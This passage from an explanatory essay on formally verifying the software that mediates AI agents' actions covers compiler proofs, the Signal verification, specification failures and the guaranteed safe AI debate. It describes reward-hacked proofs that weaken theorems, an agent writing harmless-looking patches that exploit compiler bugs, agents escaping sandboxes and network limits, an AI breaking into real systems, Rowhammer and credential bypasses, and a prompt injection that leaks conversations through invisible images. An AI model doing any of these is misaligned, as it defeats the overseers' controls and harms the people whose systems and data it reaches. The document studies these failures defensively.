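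Some languages make a separate model unnecessary. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI coding agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada in which the code includes its specification as annotations. A tool called GNATprove checks the annotated code directly. The agents' code also has to produce the published outputs for standard test inputs, exchange messages correctly with independent programs such as OpenSSL, and pass tests for secrets that leak through its running time. These tests can find faults that the proof doesn't cover, such as when two programs each satisfy their own specification but fail to communicate with each other.

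### From source code to machine code

A processor runs the instructions that a compiler produces from the source code, and the compiler may contain bugs. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct, as has been done for CompCert, a C compiler. Its correctness theorem is a refinement result, with the source program as the abstract side and the compiled program as the concrete side. If compilation succeeds, the compiled program does only what the source allows, so it also has any safety property that the source has.

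The proof shows that the compiler translates each construct correctly, and extends this to whole programs by induction on their structure. This approach seems to have worked very well. In a 2011 study, Yang and colleagues tested compilers with random programs and found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert but none in its verified optimisation passes. However, CompCert compiles only C, and even a correct compiler preserves faults in the source, such as the one that lets the dispatcher send four billion dollars.

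The other remedy is to prove the theorem about the machine code itself. This requires a mathematical model of the processor, where a state is the contents of the registers and memory, and each instruction turns one state into the next. In AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set, the instruction that adds two 32-bit numbers keeps only the last 32 bits of the result, so a proof about the compiled dispatcher would fail at the addition. It would also fail if the compiler had mistranslated the guard, because the theorem is about the compiler's output. The Anthropic and Theorem project used this approach on RISC-V programs.

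Such a theorem is about one particular file. A company can confirm that it is running that file by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. There is no equally simple way to check that a program matches a model of it.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

The most ambitious machine-code proof so far concerns libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google published the proof in November 2026. They describe their results as the first to connect the security guarantees of a widely used cryptographic protocol to unmodified code that implements it.

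According to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the team compiled libsignal for 64-bit ARM Linux with the standard Rust compiler and proved ten theorems about the compiled code. One is forward secrecy, which means a stolen key doesn't expose earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means conversations become private again some time after a temporary break-in.

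EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the theorems came from two kinds of analysis. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so only the right key can decrypt a message. The team used this method to show that the opening exchange between two users stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer. A computational proof is more realistic, because it gives the attacker some chance of guessing and shows that the chance is tiny. The team's computational proofs covered attackers with ordinary computers and assumed that the underlying ciphers are sound.

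According to Google DeepMind's announcement, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), people and several AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The 26,000 lines that people have to trust include the specifications and the description of AArch64. The agents also marked about 1% of the codebase for a second look by a person. The project took four weeks.

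An unsupervised agent could easily cheat at such a task. For the dispatcher, it could redefine "total sent" as zero and then trivially prove that the total sent never exceeds 100. AlphaProof Code guards against this by accepting a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a tool that shows how this kind of gatekeeping can work. The tool takes a file of approved definitions and theorem statements, with a placeholder for each proof, and a file containing the agent's submission. It compares the submission with the approved text and rechecks every declaration with the kernel. It rejects any proof that relies on axioms other than Lean's three standard ones.

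All of these checks are necessary. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven small Lean files that all build without errors. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one that 1 is prime. Checking the axioms exposed two of these six tricks, and running the kernel again exposed a third. The other three altered a definition or a type and passed every automated check, including one by a separate kernel written in Rust. Only a person reading the definitions would notice them. If the gatekeeper locks the definitions in advance, people have to read only the approved 26,000 lines, not whatever the agents add.

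As a further test, the team put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into copies of the program. AlphaProof Code proved that each copy violated a security theorem that holds for the current version, so the specifications are not empty.

The verified program is a small command-line harness, linked with libsignal, that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. The Android and iOS apps are different binaries, so the results carry over to them only if they run the protocol code unchanged. The proof also excludes group chats, key generation, and leaks through timing or power use. Google says the method takes a great deal of computation.

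The method would be harder to use on agent software in one respect, because many agent frameworks are written in Python. The machine code that runs a Python program belongs to the Python interpreter, which reads the program as data. A complete proof would have to include the interpreter, and Andrews and Zhang had not yet formalised most of it. A small dispatcher written in Rust and compiled to a single file is a much more realistic target.

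*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for x86, the instruction set of most servers. Zellic is a security firm that sells such services. Its proof follows a simple Linux program from launch to exit, including the startup code of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The glibc routine that compared two strings on Zellic's test machine has 316 instructions, while a simpler library for RISC-V needs 14. Glibc also chooses among several versions of some functions to suit the processor, so the proof assumes the specific processor in that machine. On a different one, the same file might run instructions that the proof doesn't cover.

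### Faults in the trusted base

An experiment on lean-zip shows where faults can remain after verification. Ten AI agents wrote this compression library in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the library without knowing that it had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, making more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but found two faults elsewhere.

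The first was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. It used the size written in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps to 23, just as the dispatcher's sum wrapped. The program then reads as much data as the file contains into those 23 bytes and overwrites whatever comes after them. Every version of Lean up to then had it.

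Agenra's core and Tether's monitor also run as Lean programs, so their proofs about quotas and labels assume that this runtime is correct and could not have revealed the fault. An attacker could exploit the fault in these programs only by getting them to request an extremely large array, which may not be possible.

Compilers are a larger part of the trusted base. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) studies how compiler bugs affect zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs). A zkVM runs a program and produces a short certificate that the run was correct, which others can check without repeating the run. The certificate applies to the compiled file, so if the compiler made a mistake, the zkVM can correctly certify a result that the source code would not produce.

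Tan and colleagues collected 88 known bugs that had made compilers produce wrong code from Rust programs. On SP1, a popular zkVM, 48 of them led to a wrong output. Existing programs rarely triggered these bugs by accident. The researchers built 13 existing programs with faulty and repaired compilers, making 552 pairs of files. The two files were identical in 447 pairs, and in the other 105 they behaved the same on every input the researchers tried.

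The results were less reassuring when a language model agent tried to trigger compiler bugs deliberately. It received 20 projects and had to write harmless-looking improvements that a faulty compiler would mistranslate. It succeeded in 11, at a median cost of about 40 dollars per project. In four cases the program gave a wrong output, and in eight it failed on a valid input.

One patch, to a program that edits signed photos, added a faster way to make small changes in brightness. A check in the code was meant to send the extreme setting of −128 to the old, slower routine, and it relied on −128 wrapping back to itself when negated in eight bits. The faulty compiler assumed that the negation could not wrap, so the check missed −128 and the fast routine ran with a change of zero. The program then presented the original photo as the darkened one. Reviewers could have proved the new source code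 equivalent to the old without preventing the attack.

These figures don't show how many projects are vulnerable today. For 35 of the 60 bugs in LLVM, the part of the Rust compiler that generates machine code, the researchers had to remove an existing fix from a recent version of LLVM. But projects often keep using old compilers for a long time, and an attacker may know of an unreported bug.

The same attack could work on a dispatcher if a coding agent helps maintain it. Havoc covers any tool call the AI makes, but not a change to the dispatcher's own code that the AI persuades someone to accept. Tan and colleagues recommend treating the compiler as part of the trusted base and tracking its known bugs. A verified compiler or a proof about the machine code would be stronger protection.

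### What static analysers trust

A static analyser reads the same source files that the developer compiles, so it doesn't depend on a separate model that may go out of date. Analysers for C also usually account for the size of variables. The interval analysis of the dispatcher described earlier missed the overflow because it used whole numbers with no size limit. An analyser that accounted for 32-bit variables would calculate that `spent + amount` might reach 2,147,483,747, 100 more than the variable can hold, and would correctly raise an alarm.

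But the analyser's model of C is part of its own code. If its developers misunderstood what an operation does, it may wrongly pass every program that uses the operation. It also assumes that the compiler is correct, so it would pass the photo patch. Verasco, the analyser that Jourdan and colleagues proved sound, avoids both problems because it works with CompCert, so its results also hold for the compiled program. For Python and JavaScript, developers have to trust both the analyser and the interpreter.

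### Fetzer's objection

Even a proof about machine code describes an ideal processor. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can therefore guarantee what a physical computer will do. A proof shows only what follows from its premises. A premise such as "this instruction adds two numbers" can be true by definition for an abstract machine, but for a real chip it is a claim about cause and effect that only observation can support. Even a rigorous proof leaves any conclusion about the chip as uncertain as that claim.

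The article angered many computer scientists, but its conclusion is hard to dispute. A stray particle, for example, can flip a bit in memory. If `spent` is 96 and the bit worth 64 changes to zero, the dispatcher will act as though it had spent only 32 dollars and may send another 68, for a total of 164.

The best reply is that engineers also rely on calculations about bridges without expecting them to guarantee the steel. A proof reduces the question of whether a program works to a list of assumptions that people can test one at a time. For example, they can test a description of AArch64 by running each instruction on real chips with many values and comparing the results with the description. Those tests support every proof that uses the same description, whereas testing one dispatcher gives little evidence about another.

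This reply works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. For decades programmers assumed that a program can't change memory it has no permission to write to. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can flip bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading the neighbouring rows, an effect now known as Rowhammer. An AI that can run its own code on the dispatcher's machine might be able to change `spent` without making a tool call. Once people know about the problem, they can reduce the risk by using error-correcting memory or running the dispatcher on a separate computer.

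## Whether the specification says what was wanted

The payment dispatcher can overspend if the theorem is about the wrong quantity, even if the chip works perfectly and the proof covers the exact machine code that runs.

The proofs so far treated `send(amount)` as a single event. In practice, that function contacts a bank over a network, and programmers often make such functions try again when no reply arrives:

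```
send(amount):
    repeat up to 4 times:
        post a payment of amount to the bank
        if the bank replies within 10 seconds:
            return
```

The AI asks for a payment of 60 dollars. The dispatcher raises `spent` to 60 and calls `send`. The bank pays, but the network loses its reply, so `send` posts the payment again and the bank pays again. `spent` is still 60, and the theorem that it never exceeds 100 holds, but 120 dollars have left the account. If `send` makes four attempts, one approved payment of 100 dollars could cost the company 400.

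### Counting what leaves the program

A better specification is about the payment requests themselves. Let E be the list of requests that the program has posted to the bank. The constraint becomes

sum(E) ≤ 100.

The guard tests `spent`, so the proof needs the invariant `spent` = sum(E). Without retries, each approved payment adds the same amount to both sides. When a payment of 60 is retried, `spent` rises by 60 but E gains two entries of 60, so the equation fails and the verifier reports an error. A bounded search would return the failing run, in which a payment of 60 is followed by a lost reply and a second attempt.

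This works only if the model includes the right details. Moon and Varshney also state their policy in terms of emitted events, but a model that records one event per call to `send` would hide the retry inside that event. The verifier must also treat the bank's reply as unknown, like the AI's action. If the model assumes that every reply arrives, the second attempt never happens in the model and the proof succeeds.

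One repair is to count every attempt against the limit. The dispatcher would then refuse to retry the payment of 60, and the company might not know whether the bank had paid. The usual alternative is to give each approved payment an identifier and send that identifier with every attempt, so the bank can ignore duplicates. The constraint then applies to the total of the payments, with each identifier counted once. But the account is safe only if the bank does ignore duplicates, so the bank's behaviour becomes part of the trusted base.

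### Kinds of specification failure

The retry is one of several ways in which a valid proof can establish less than people think.

| Failure | Example for the dispatcher | Why the proof gives false comfort |
|---|---|---|
| The specification restates the code | "No payment exceeds 100", copied from the faulty guard `amount <= 100` | It is true of the faulty dispatcher, which can still exceed the total |
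| Nothing can trigger the rule | "Every payment in `refunds` goes to the customer's own card", when the program never writes to `refunds` | The list is always empty, so the rule is true wherever the money goes |
| The proof covers too few uses | "The total never exceeds 100", proved for a harness that makes one payment | The faulty dispatcher needs two payments to break the limit |
| The specification omits an assumption | "`spent` never exceeds 100", when nobody has stated that each approved payment leaves once | A retry moves money that `spent` does not count |

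Omitting an assumption often causes the verifier to reject a correct program, which reveals the omission. The omission is more dangerous when the theorem can be proved without the assumption. For example, the dispatcher's guard keeps `spent` at or below 100 even if amounts can be negative, so a verifier would accept the theorem without the assumption that amounts are nonnegative. But a negative payment lowers `spent`, which allows a later payment to be excessive.

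Tolmach and Klaus point out that rewarding an AI agent for finishing proofs gives it an incentive to weaken the theorems it is asked to prove. Weakening a theorem is often easier than finding and fixing the bug in the code.

### A library that is safe to read once

Lim and colleagues wrote a small example library to show how a proof can cover too few uses. A program opens a stream of data and receives a handle, which is a record of the stream's capacity `cap` and the current position `pos`. It then reads from the stream as often as it likes and closes the handle. The reading function works roughly as follows:

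```
read(h, len):
    if h.pos >= h.cap: return 0
    if len > h.cap: len = h.cap      # should use h.cap - h.pos
    copy len bytes, starting at position h.pos
    h.pos = h.pos + len
```

The function compares each request with the whole capacity instead of the remaining capacity. The faulty dispatcher makes the same mistake by comparing each payment with the whole limit.

The library's fuzz harness opens a handle, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the handle. On the first read `pos` is 0, so `cap` equals `cap - pos` and the mistake has no effect. The pipeline that Anthropic and Theorem built can therefore prove that this harness does not crash on any input up to 64 MB.

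Suppose another program reads a 64-byte stream in two pieces of 40 bytes. After the first read, `pos` is 40. The second request is below the capacity of 64, so the function copies bytes 40 to 79, and the last 16 lie beyond the end of the stream. Reading in pieces is normal, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

The fuzz harnesses of real libraries also leave out many functions. In the 29 libraries that Lim and colleagues examined, the harness used an average of 22.1% of the functions the library offers. For cJSON, a library for reading JSON, the figure was 6.5%.

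### Generating every legal sequence of calls

Their remedy is a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and its argument, and a loop carries out the operations until the input ends. Some inputs now make the harness open a stream and read from it twice, so trying to prove that the harness never crashes will expose the bug.

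The harness can't simply make calls in any order. Reading from a closed handle may crash, and that would be the caller's fault. The harness therefore keeps a variable that records whether a handle is open, and it skips illegal operations. To find out what is legal, AI agents study the library's code and documentation. They write the rules about order in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For reading, the rule is

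(¬read **W** open) ∧ **G**(close → **X**(¬read **W** open)).

"¬read **W** open" means no read happens before the next open, if there is one. **G** means "always" and **X** means "from the next call". Together they forbid reading before the first open or between a close and the next open. Rules about values, such as not asking for more bytes than the buffer can hold, go into the harness's code.

The new harnesses use 89.3% of the libraries' functions on average. They are useful even without a proof, because running them as ordinary fuzz tests exposed new bugs.

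Proving them is harder because the proof needs a loop invariant, here that `pos` never exceeds `cap` while a handle is open. The faulty function breaks this invariant by moving `pos` from 40 to 80 in a 64-byte stream. A repaired function copies at most `cap - pos` bytes, so the new position is at most `cap`. The prover must also show that the harness's state matches the library's, for instance that a usable handle exists whenever the harness's variable is "open".

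Lim and colleagues describe a proof about such a harness as a proof about every well-behaved client, but their sample harness doesn't cover every such client. It keeps only one handle open at a time, takes the length of each stream from a single byte, and never requests more than 63 bytes. The proof would miss a fault that needs two open handles or a stream of more than 255 bytes. It might also miss a fault in reading exactly 64 bytes, which is legal and which the original fuzz harness did.

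These gaps are easy to fix once somebody notices them, so people need to be able to read the harness. The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness for either would be too large to review properly.

### Three checks on PocketFlow's specifications

Moon and Varshney tried to detect bad specifications with the three automatic checks in their PocketFlow pipeline. The resolution check only confirms that the Dafny code is well formed. The vacuity check removes most of the invariant and passes if verification then fails. For the dispatcher that stores the remaining money in `left`, the check would delete the fact that `spent + left` equals 100.

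The discrimination check inserts a plausible mistake, such as replacing `spent + left = 100` with `left = 100`, which stops being true after the first payment. Verification should fail again. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers insert small faults to see whether their tests detect them.

One specification passed all three checks even though one of its safety rules was empty. It concerned a workflow that retrieves documents to answer questions. The pipeline's template for safety rules had no field for this kind of action. Suppose its nearest field was a list called `files_read`, with the rule

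∀*p* ∈ `files_read`: *p* is inside the workspace.

When the language model did not have the program's code, it used the template's field as a stand-in for the retrieved documents, so the rule applied to them. When it had the code, it determined that the field did not fit and never wrote to it, so the list stayed empty. Because a statement about every member of an empty list is true, the agent could have retrieved any document without violating the rule.

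The checks missed this because they test damaged versions of the invariant that describes how the dispatcher works. That invariant was sound, so the damaged versions failed as they should. No check tested each safety rule separately. Moon and Varshney propose adding a check for each rule to confirm that the program can reach a state where the rule has something to apply to. For the dispatcher, one run with one recorded payment would be enough.

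Even that check would not reveal the retry problem, since payments do occur. A better test would be to change the dispatcher so that it posts every payment twice, then run the proof again. The proof of the theorem about `spent` would still succeed, which would show that the theorem doesn't rule out duplicate payments. But a developer would only try this change if they had already thought of duplicates.

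### How faithful machine-written statements are

Language models now write many formal statements, and several groups have measured how often these match the original text. Much of this work is about mathematics, where the original is already fairly precise.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but two language model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original statements. (An earlier version of the study, which Tolmach and Klaus cite, reported 89.5% and 60.5%.) Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected, and confirmed errors in 54.

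One error concerned the claim that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation omitted the assumption that the matrices are invertible. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

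Compiler feedback caused part of the gap. It raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were statements the judges rejected. An agent that keeps editing a statement until the errors disappear can easily lose its intended meaning.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the only judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it had written itself without tools. Two newer language models reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classified only 4 as real errors. One reviewer was Opus 5.5, which therefore assessed some of its own work, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations. But the improvement is too large for these problems to explain. *Paper2Lean* (2026), which formalises research papers, had similar success, with experts judging 473 of the 494 items they examined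 to be faithful.

As errors become rarer, it gets harder to find them with an imperfect judge. Let *e* be the share of translations that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

Suppose a check accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of good ones. If 30% of all translations are wrong, 79% of the rejected ones are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%, and whoever reviews the rejections would mostly be looking at good translations.

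### Mistakes that disappear in translation

Studies like these usually start from true statements. Someone verifying a program also needs the translation to preserve mistakes, because the purpose of verification is to find them.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions. They altered each step to make it false, had eight language models translate both versions into Lean, and used an automated prover to try to prove or refute the translations. If a false step became a provable statement, the model had silently corrected the error while translating.

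One original step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45. The altered version replaced 45 with 51. A model called Kimina translated the false version with *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false conclusion follows. For the original version, Kimina had correctly made *x* a real number.

All four models trained specifically for translation often made such corrections, and the one that handled true statements best generally did so most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made them much less often. The test gives only a lower bound on unfaithfulness, because a system that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

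*LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, had the same problem. Experts judged its handling unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean would not compile the mistaken statement, so the system kept revising it until it was correct, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A specification writer that works this way could correct a company's mistaken rule, or change a correct rule to suit faulty code, without reporting the change.

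### Specifications for programs

Two studies used Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against written specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 581 programming-contest problems and asked them to write a specification for each. The researchers then tested the specifications on concrete cases, including inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs.

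Their illustration is a search for the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, with −1 as the answer if the number is absent. Four plausible specifications are each wrong in a different way:

| Flaw in the specification | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| It requires every number to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| It doesn't require the list to be sorted | It accepts the list 3, 2, 3 |
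| It doesn't allow the answer −1 | It rejects the correct answer when 24 is absent |
| It accepts any position that holds the number | It accepts position 3 for 20, which first appears at position 1 |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8%. Current models would probably score higher. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should on 76.6% of the problems, so many of its failures came from also accepting something wrong. It wrote working Python programs for 153 of 187 problems whose specifications it had got wrong, so the problems weren't simply too hard for it. When it judged its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191.

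*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 machine-written contracts that had already passed verification, mostly from older models such as GPT-4o. Only 42.3% also passed a vacuity check, a set of test cases and a comparison with a reference contract. That figure may be too low, since the comparison sometimes fails only because the prover doesn't reach an answer. The test cases alone rejected 23.6%.

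The vacuity check flagged only 104 of the contracts. Most of the other flawed contracts did set requirements, but the wrong ones. One was for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would allow the answer [9]. Wang and colleagues also examined 61 suspicious reference contracts from published benchmarks and found probable defects in 36.

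Testing a specification on concrete cases seems the most practical of these checks for a company. An operator may not understand a formula about `spent` but can easily say whether two payments of 60 should be allowed after one request.

The operator's answer also provides information that was already given in the studies. A contest problem states its rules in full, but "spend at most 100 dollars" doesn't specify whether the limit applies per session or per customer, or whether bank fees and failed payments count. Even a perfectly faithful translation would leave these questions open or settle them by accident.

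### Whether static analysis avoids the problem

Static analysis avoids most of the difficulties above for properties that are built into the analyser. No language model has to guess what a new customer meant. Experts can review each property once, and thousands of users then rely on it and have a chance to notice mistakes.

It doesn't avoid all of them. The theorem about the stream library was also about a standard property, the absence of crashes, and it missed the bug because the harness made only one read. An analyser that starts from the same harness would miss it too.

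An analyser can instead examine `read` by itself and allow any position and requested length. It would then find that `pos + len` can exceed `cap`, without needing a harness. But it would also analyse handles that no legal program could produce, such as one whose recorded capacity is larger than its data, and raise false alarms about them. To remove those alarms, someone has to write a specification of which handles are legal.

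The larger limitation is that an analyser's built-in checks seldom cover the rule an operator cares about. Posting a payment twice doesn't crash the program, overflow a number or read outside an array, so a standard analyser would report nothing. The analyser in *When Agents Do Not Stop* looks for costly loops without an effective limit, but this loop has a limit of four. If the developer adds the assertion `spent <= 100`, the analyser checks the same inadequate statement as the original theorem.

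Operators could gain the analysers' advantage by sharing specifications for common rules. Many companies need a spending limit, and one carefully reviewed definition could cover retries, negative amounts and simultaneous calls for all of them. Each company would still have to choose its limit and connect the definition to the requests its own software sends.

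## What verified mediation leaves uncovered

Suppose a company's dispatcher posts at most 100 dollars in payments, the specification counts every payment correctly, and the proof covers the machine code that runs. The AI could still tell a customer that no refund is due when one is, or spend the 100 dollars on something harmful. The AI could also bypass the dispatcher if someone left the bank password in a file it can read.

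Nobody seems to have measured how much AI risk such a boundary removes. Researchers have mostly argued about a more ambitious plan to prove that an AI's actions won't cause harm in the world.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Seventeen researchers set out this plan under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
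- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

The proof about the payment dispatcher has the same structure, but its world model ends where the payment request leaves the program. A fuller model would include the people who receive the money and what they do with it. The specification could then require that no payment funds a fraud, which a rule about amounts can't express.

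Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect the world model to be perfect. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe for *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is one in 10,000, but only about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. An agent that runs for a long time therefore needs either an extremely accurate model or periodic new proofs.

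People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a range of possible behaviours for each person and proving the specification for all of them, which amounts to applying havoc to people. A wider range makes the assumption safer but reduces what can be proved. For example, if a customer might do anything with a refund, no refund can be proved harmless.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to build the requirement for proof into hardware. Chips would run only software that carries a proof that it meets the chip's specification, and secure hardware in drones and laboratory machines would check every action against formal rules. They argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. In their main example, terrorists use AI to design, manufacture and spread a virus. The design software, the data centre, the DNA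 synthesis machine and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety, so any one working check would stop the attack.

This proposal also covers AIs that verified mediation misses. A company's dispatcher restrains only the AI behind it, and anyone can download an open model and run it without a dispatcher. A verified DNA synthesizer would reject a dangerous order from either AI.

### Whether anyone can model harm

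In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that we have no adequate symbolic description of the physical and social world. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers formally verified the lander's software, but nobody proved that the rover would land. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions. About half of past missions failed, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%.

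Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a body of 36 trillion cells for years, starting from measurements nobody can make. For misinformation, it isn't even clear whose minds to model, because users could send a chatbot's answers to anyone.

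Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a popular testing tool for Python and likes formal verification, but he thinks the plan only moves the problem. The AI's developers have to convince people that the world model is accurate instead of convincing them that the AI is safe.

Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it never excludes something that could happen. To show that a virus can't infect people, for instance, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a sound static analyser rejects some correct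 programs.

That is a good answer to the demand for whole-body simulation, though Ammann accepts that the pairwise test is far beyond current science. The test also covers only one way DNA can cause harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker to me because an attacker has to predict only the one path its plan will take, while a safety proof has to cover every path. An AI can also do serious damage through carelessness, without predicting much.

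The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Ammann said the approach suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds replied that its supporters cite such closed domains to argue that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to argue that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

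### Rules that need no world model

Dickson's argument has little force against a rule such as "the dispatcher never posts more than 100 dollars in payments". That rule is about what the program sends, so it holds whatever the bank or the customer does next. The same is true of "the agent connects only to addresses on this list" and "the agent deletes nothing outside this folder". Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold in every possible world at the top of their scale of world models, because these specifications don't rely on a model that could be wrong.

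Omohundro used this idea to answer the criticism about DNA. In a comment on Ammann's article, he said that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to be provably unable to make anything else. His paper with Tegmark had described designs "provably safe for humans", so the critics' reading was fair, but the list is a much more practical proposal. Experts still have to decide which sequences are dangerous, because the proof guarantees only that the machine can't make sequences that aren't on the list.

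Moon and Varshney argue that many of the most feared acts of an advanced AI also have to cross a boundary of this kind. An AI can't copy its own weights to another computer, move money irreversibly or disable its monitoring without taking some action that the mediating software could refuse. This seems to me the strongest argument for verified mediation, because a simple rule can block a very harmful plan even if nobody predicted it.

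Nearly everything built since 2023 is of this simpler kind. Moon and Varshney verified a small agent framework, Anthropic and Theorem proved that library test programs don't crash, and Google DeepMind verified the code of Signal's protocol. Hatfield-Dodds now has impressive demonstrations for software, but I know of no comparable proof whose specification mentions harm to people. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites learned world models with measurable error, but a world model that a verifier can fully analyse is still a goal it sets for the next generation of agents.

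Funding has moved in the same direction. ARIA, a British research agency where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper came out, runs the Safeguarded AI programme. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said the programme had abandoned the selection process for one of its main parts and would extend its tools beyond controlling physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has focused on these tools and on cybersecurity since May 2026, a change ARIA attributes to rapid progress in AI.

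### Effects outside the interface

Rules at a boundary are worth little if the AI can go around it. For the payment dispatcher, effect exclusivity requires at least the following:

- **Operating system.** No program that the AI runs can change the dispatcher's memory or files, or gain the privileges to do so.
- **Credentials.** Only the dispatcher can use the bank key. No copy remains in a log or a settings file, and the AI can't obtain a new key, for example by resetting a password through an email account it can read.
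- **Network.** Only the dispatcher can reach the bank, either directly or through another service that forwards requests.

A proof about the dispatcher can't establish that the AI has no way around it. Two companies could run exactly the same verified dispatcher while one of them also keeps a copy of the bank key on the machine where the AI runs its scripts. Those scripts could use the key without going through the dispatcher, so only the other company's account is safe. Anything proved from the code alone holds for both companies, so it can't show which account is safe.

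This assumption failed at Anthropic in 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking skills in environments that an outside partner had built. The instructions told the AI that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, and neither knew. In four cases the AI broke into real organisations' systems. The earliest was in January, and Anthropic found none of them until July.

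A proof about the test software would not have revealed the open connection, because the fault was in how people had set up the machines. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run might have exposed the mistake, because the attempt would have succeeded. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet and watching the logs in real time would have helped.

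Isolation can also fail when nobody has left a connection open by mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during internal tests the same summer. They couldn't connect to the internet directly, but they could use a shared service that supplied software packages, and they found a way to make it send requests for them. The service also let them communicate between test runs that were supposed to be separate.

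Even an AI's reply to its user can leak data. In an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, planted text made the AI include an invisible image in its answers. The image's web address contained the user's conversation, so when the app fetched the image, it sent the conversation to the attacker. A designer who assumed the agent could affect the outside world only through its tools would have missed this.

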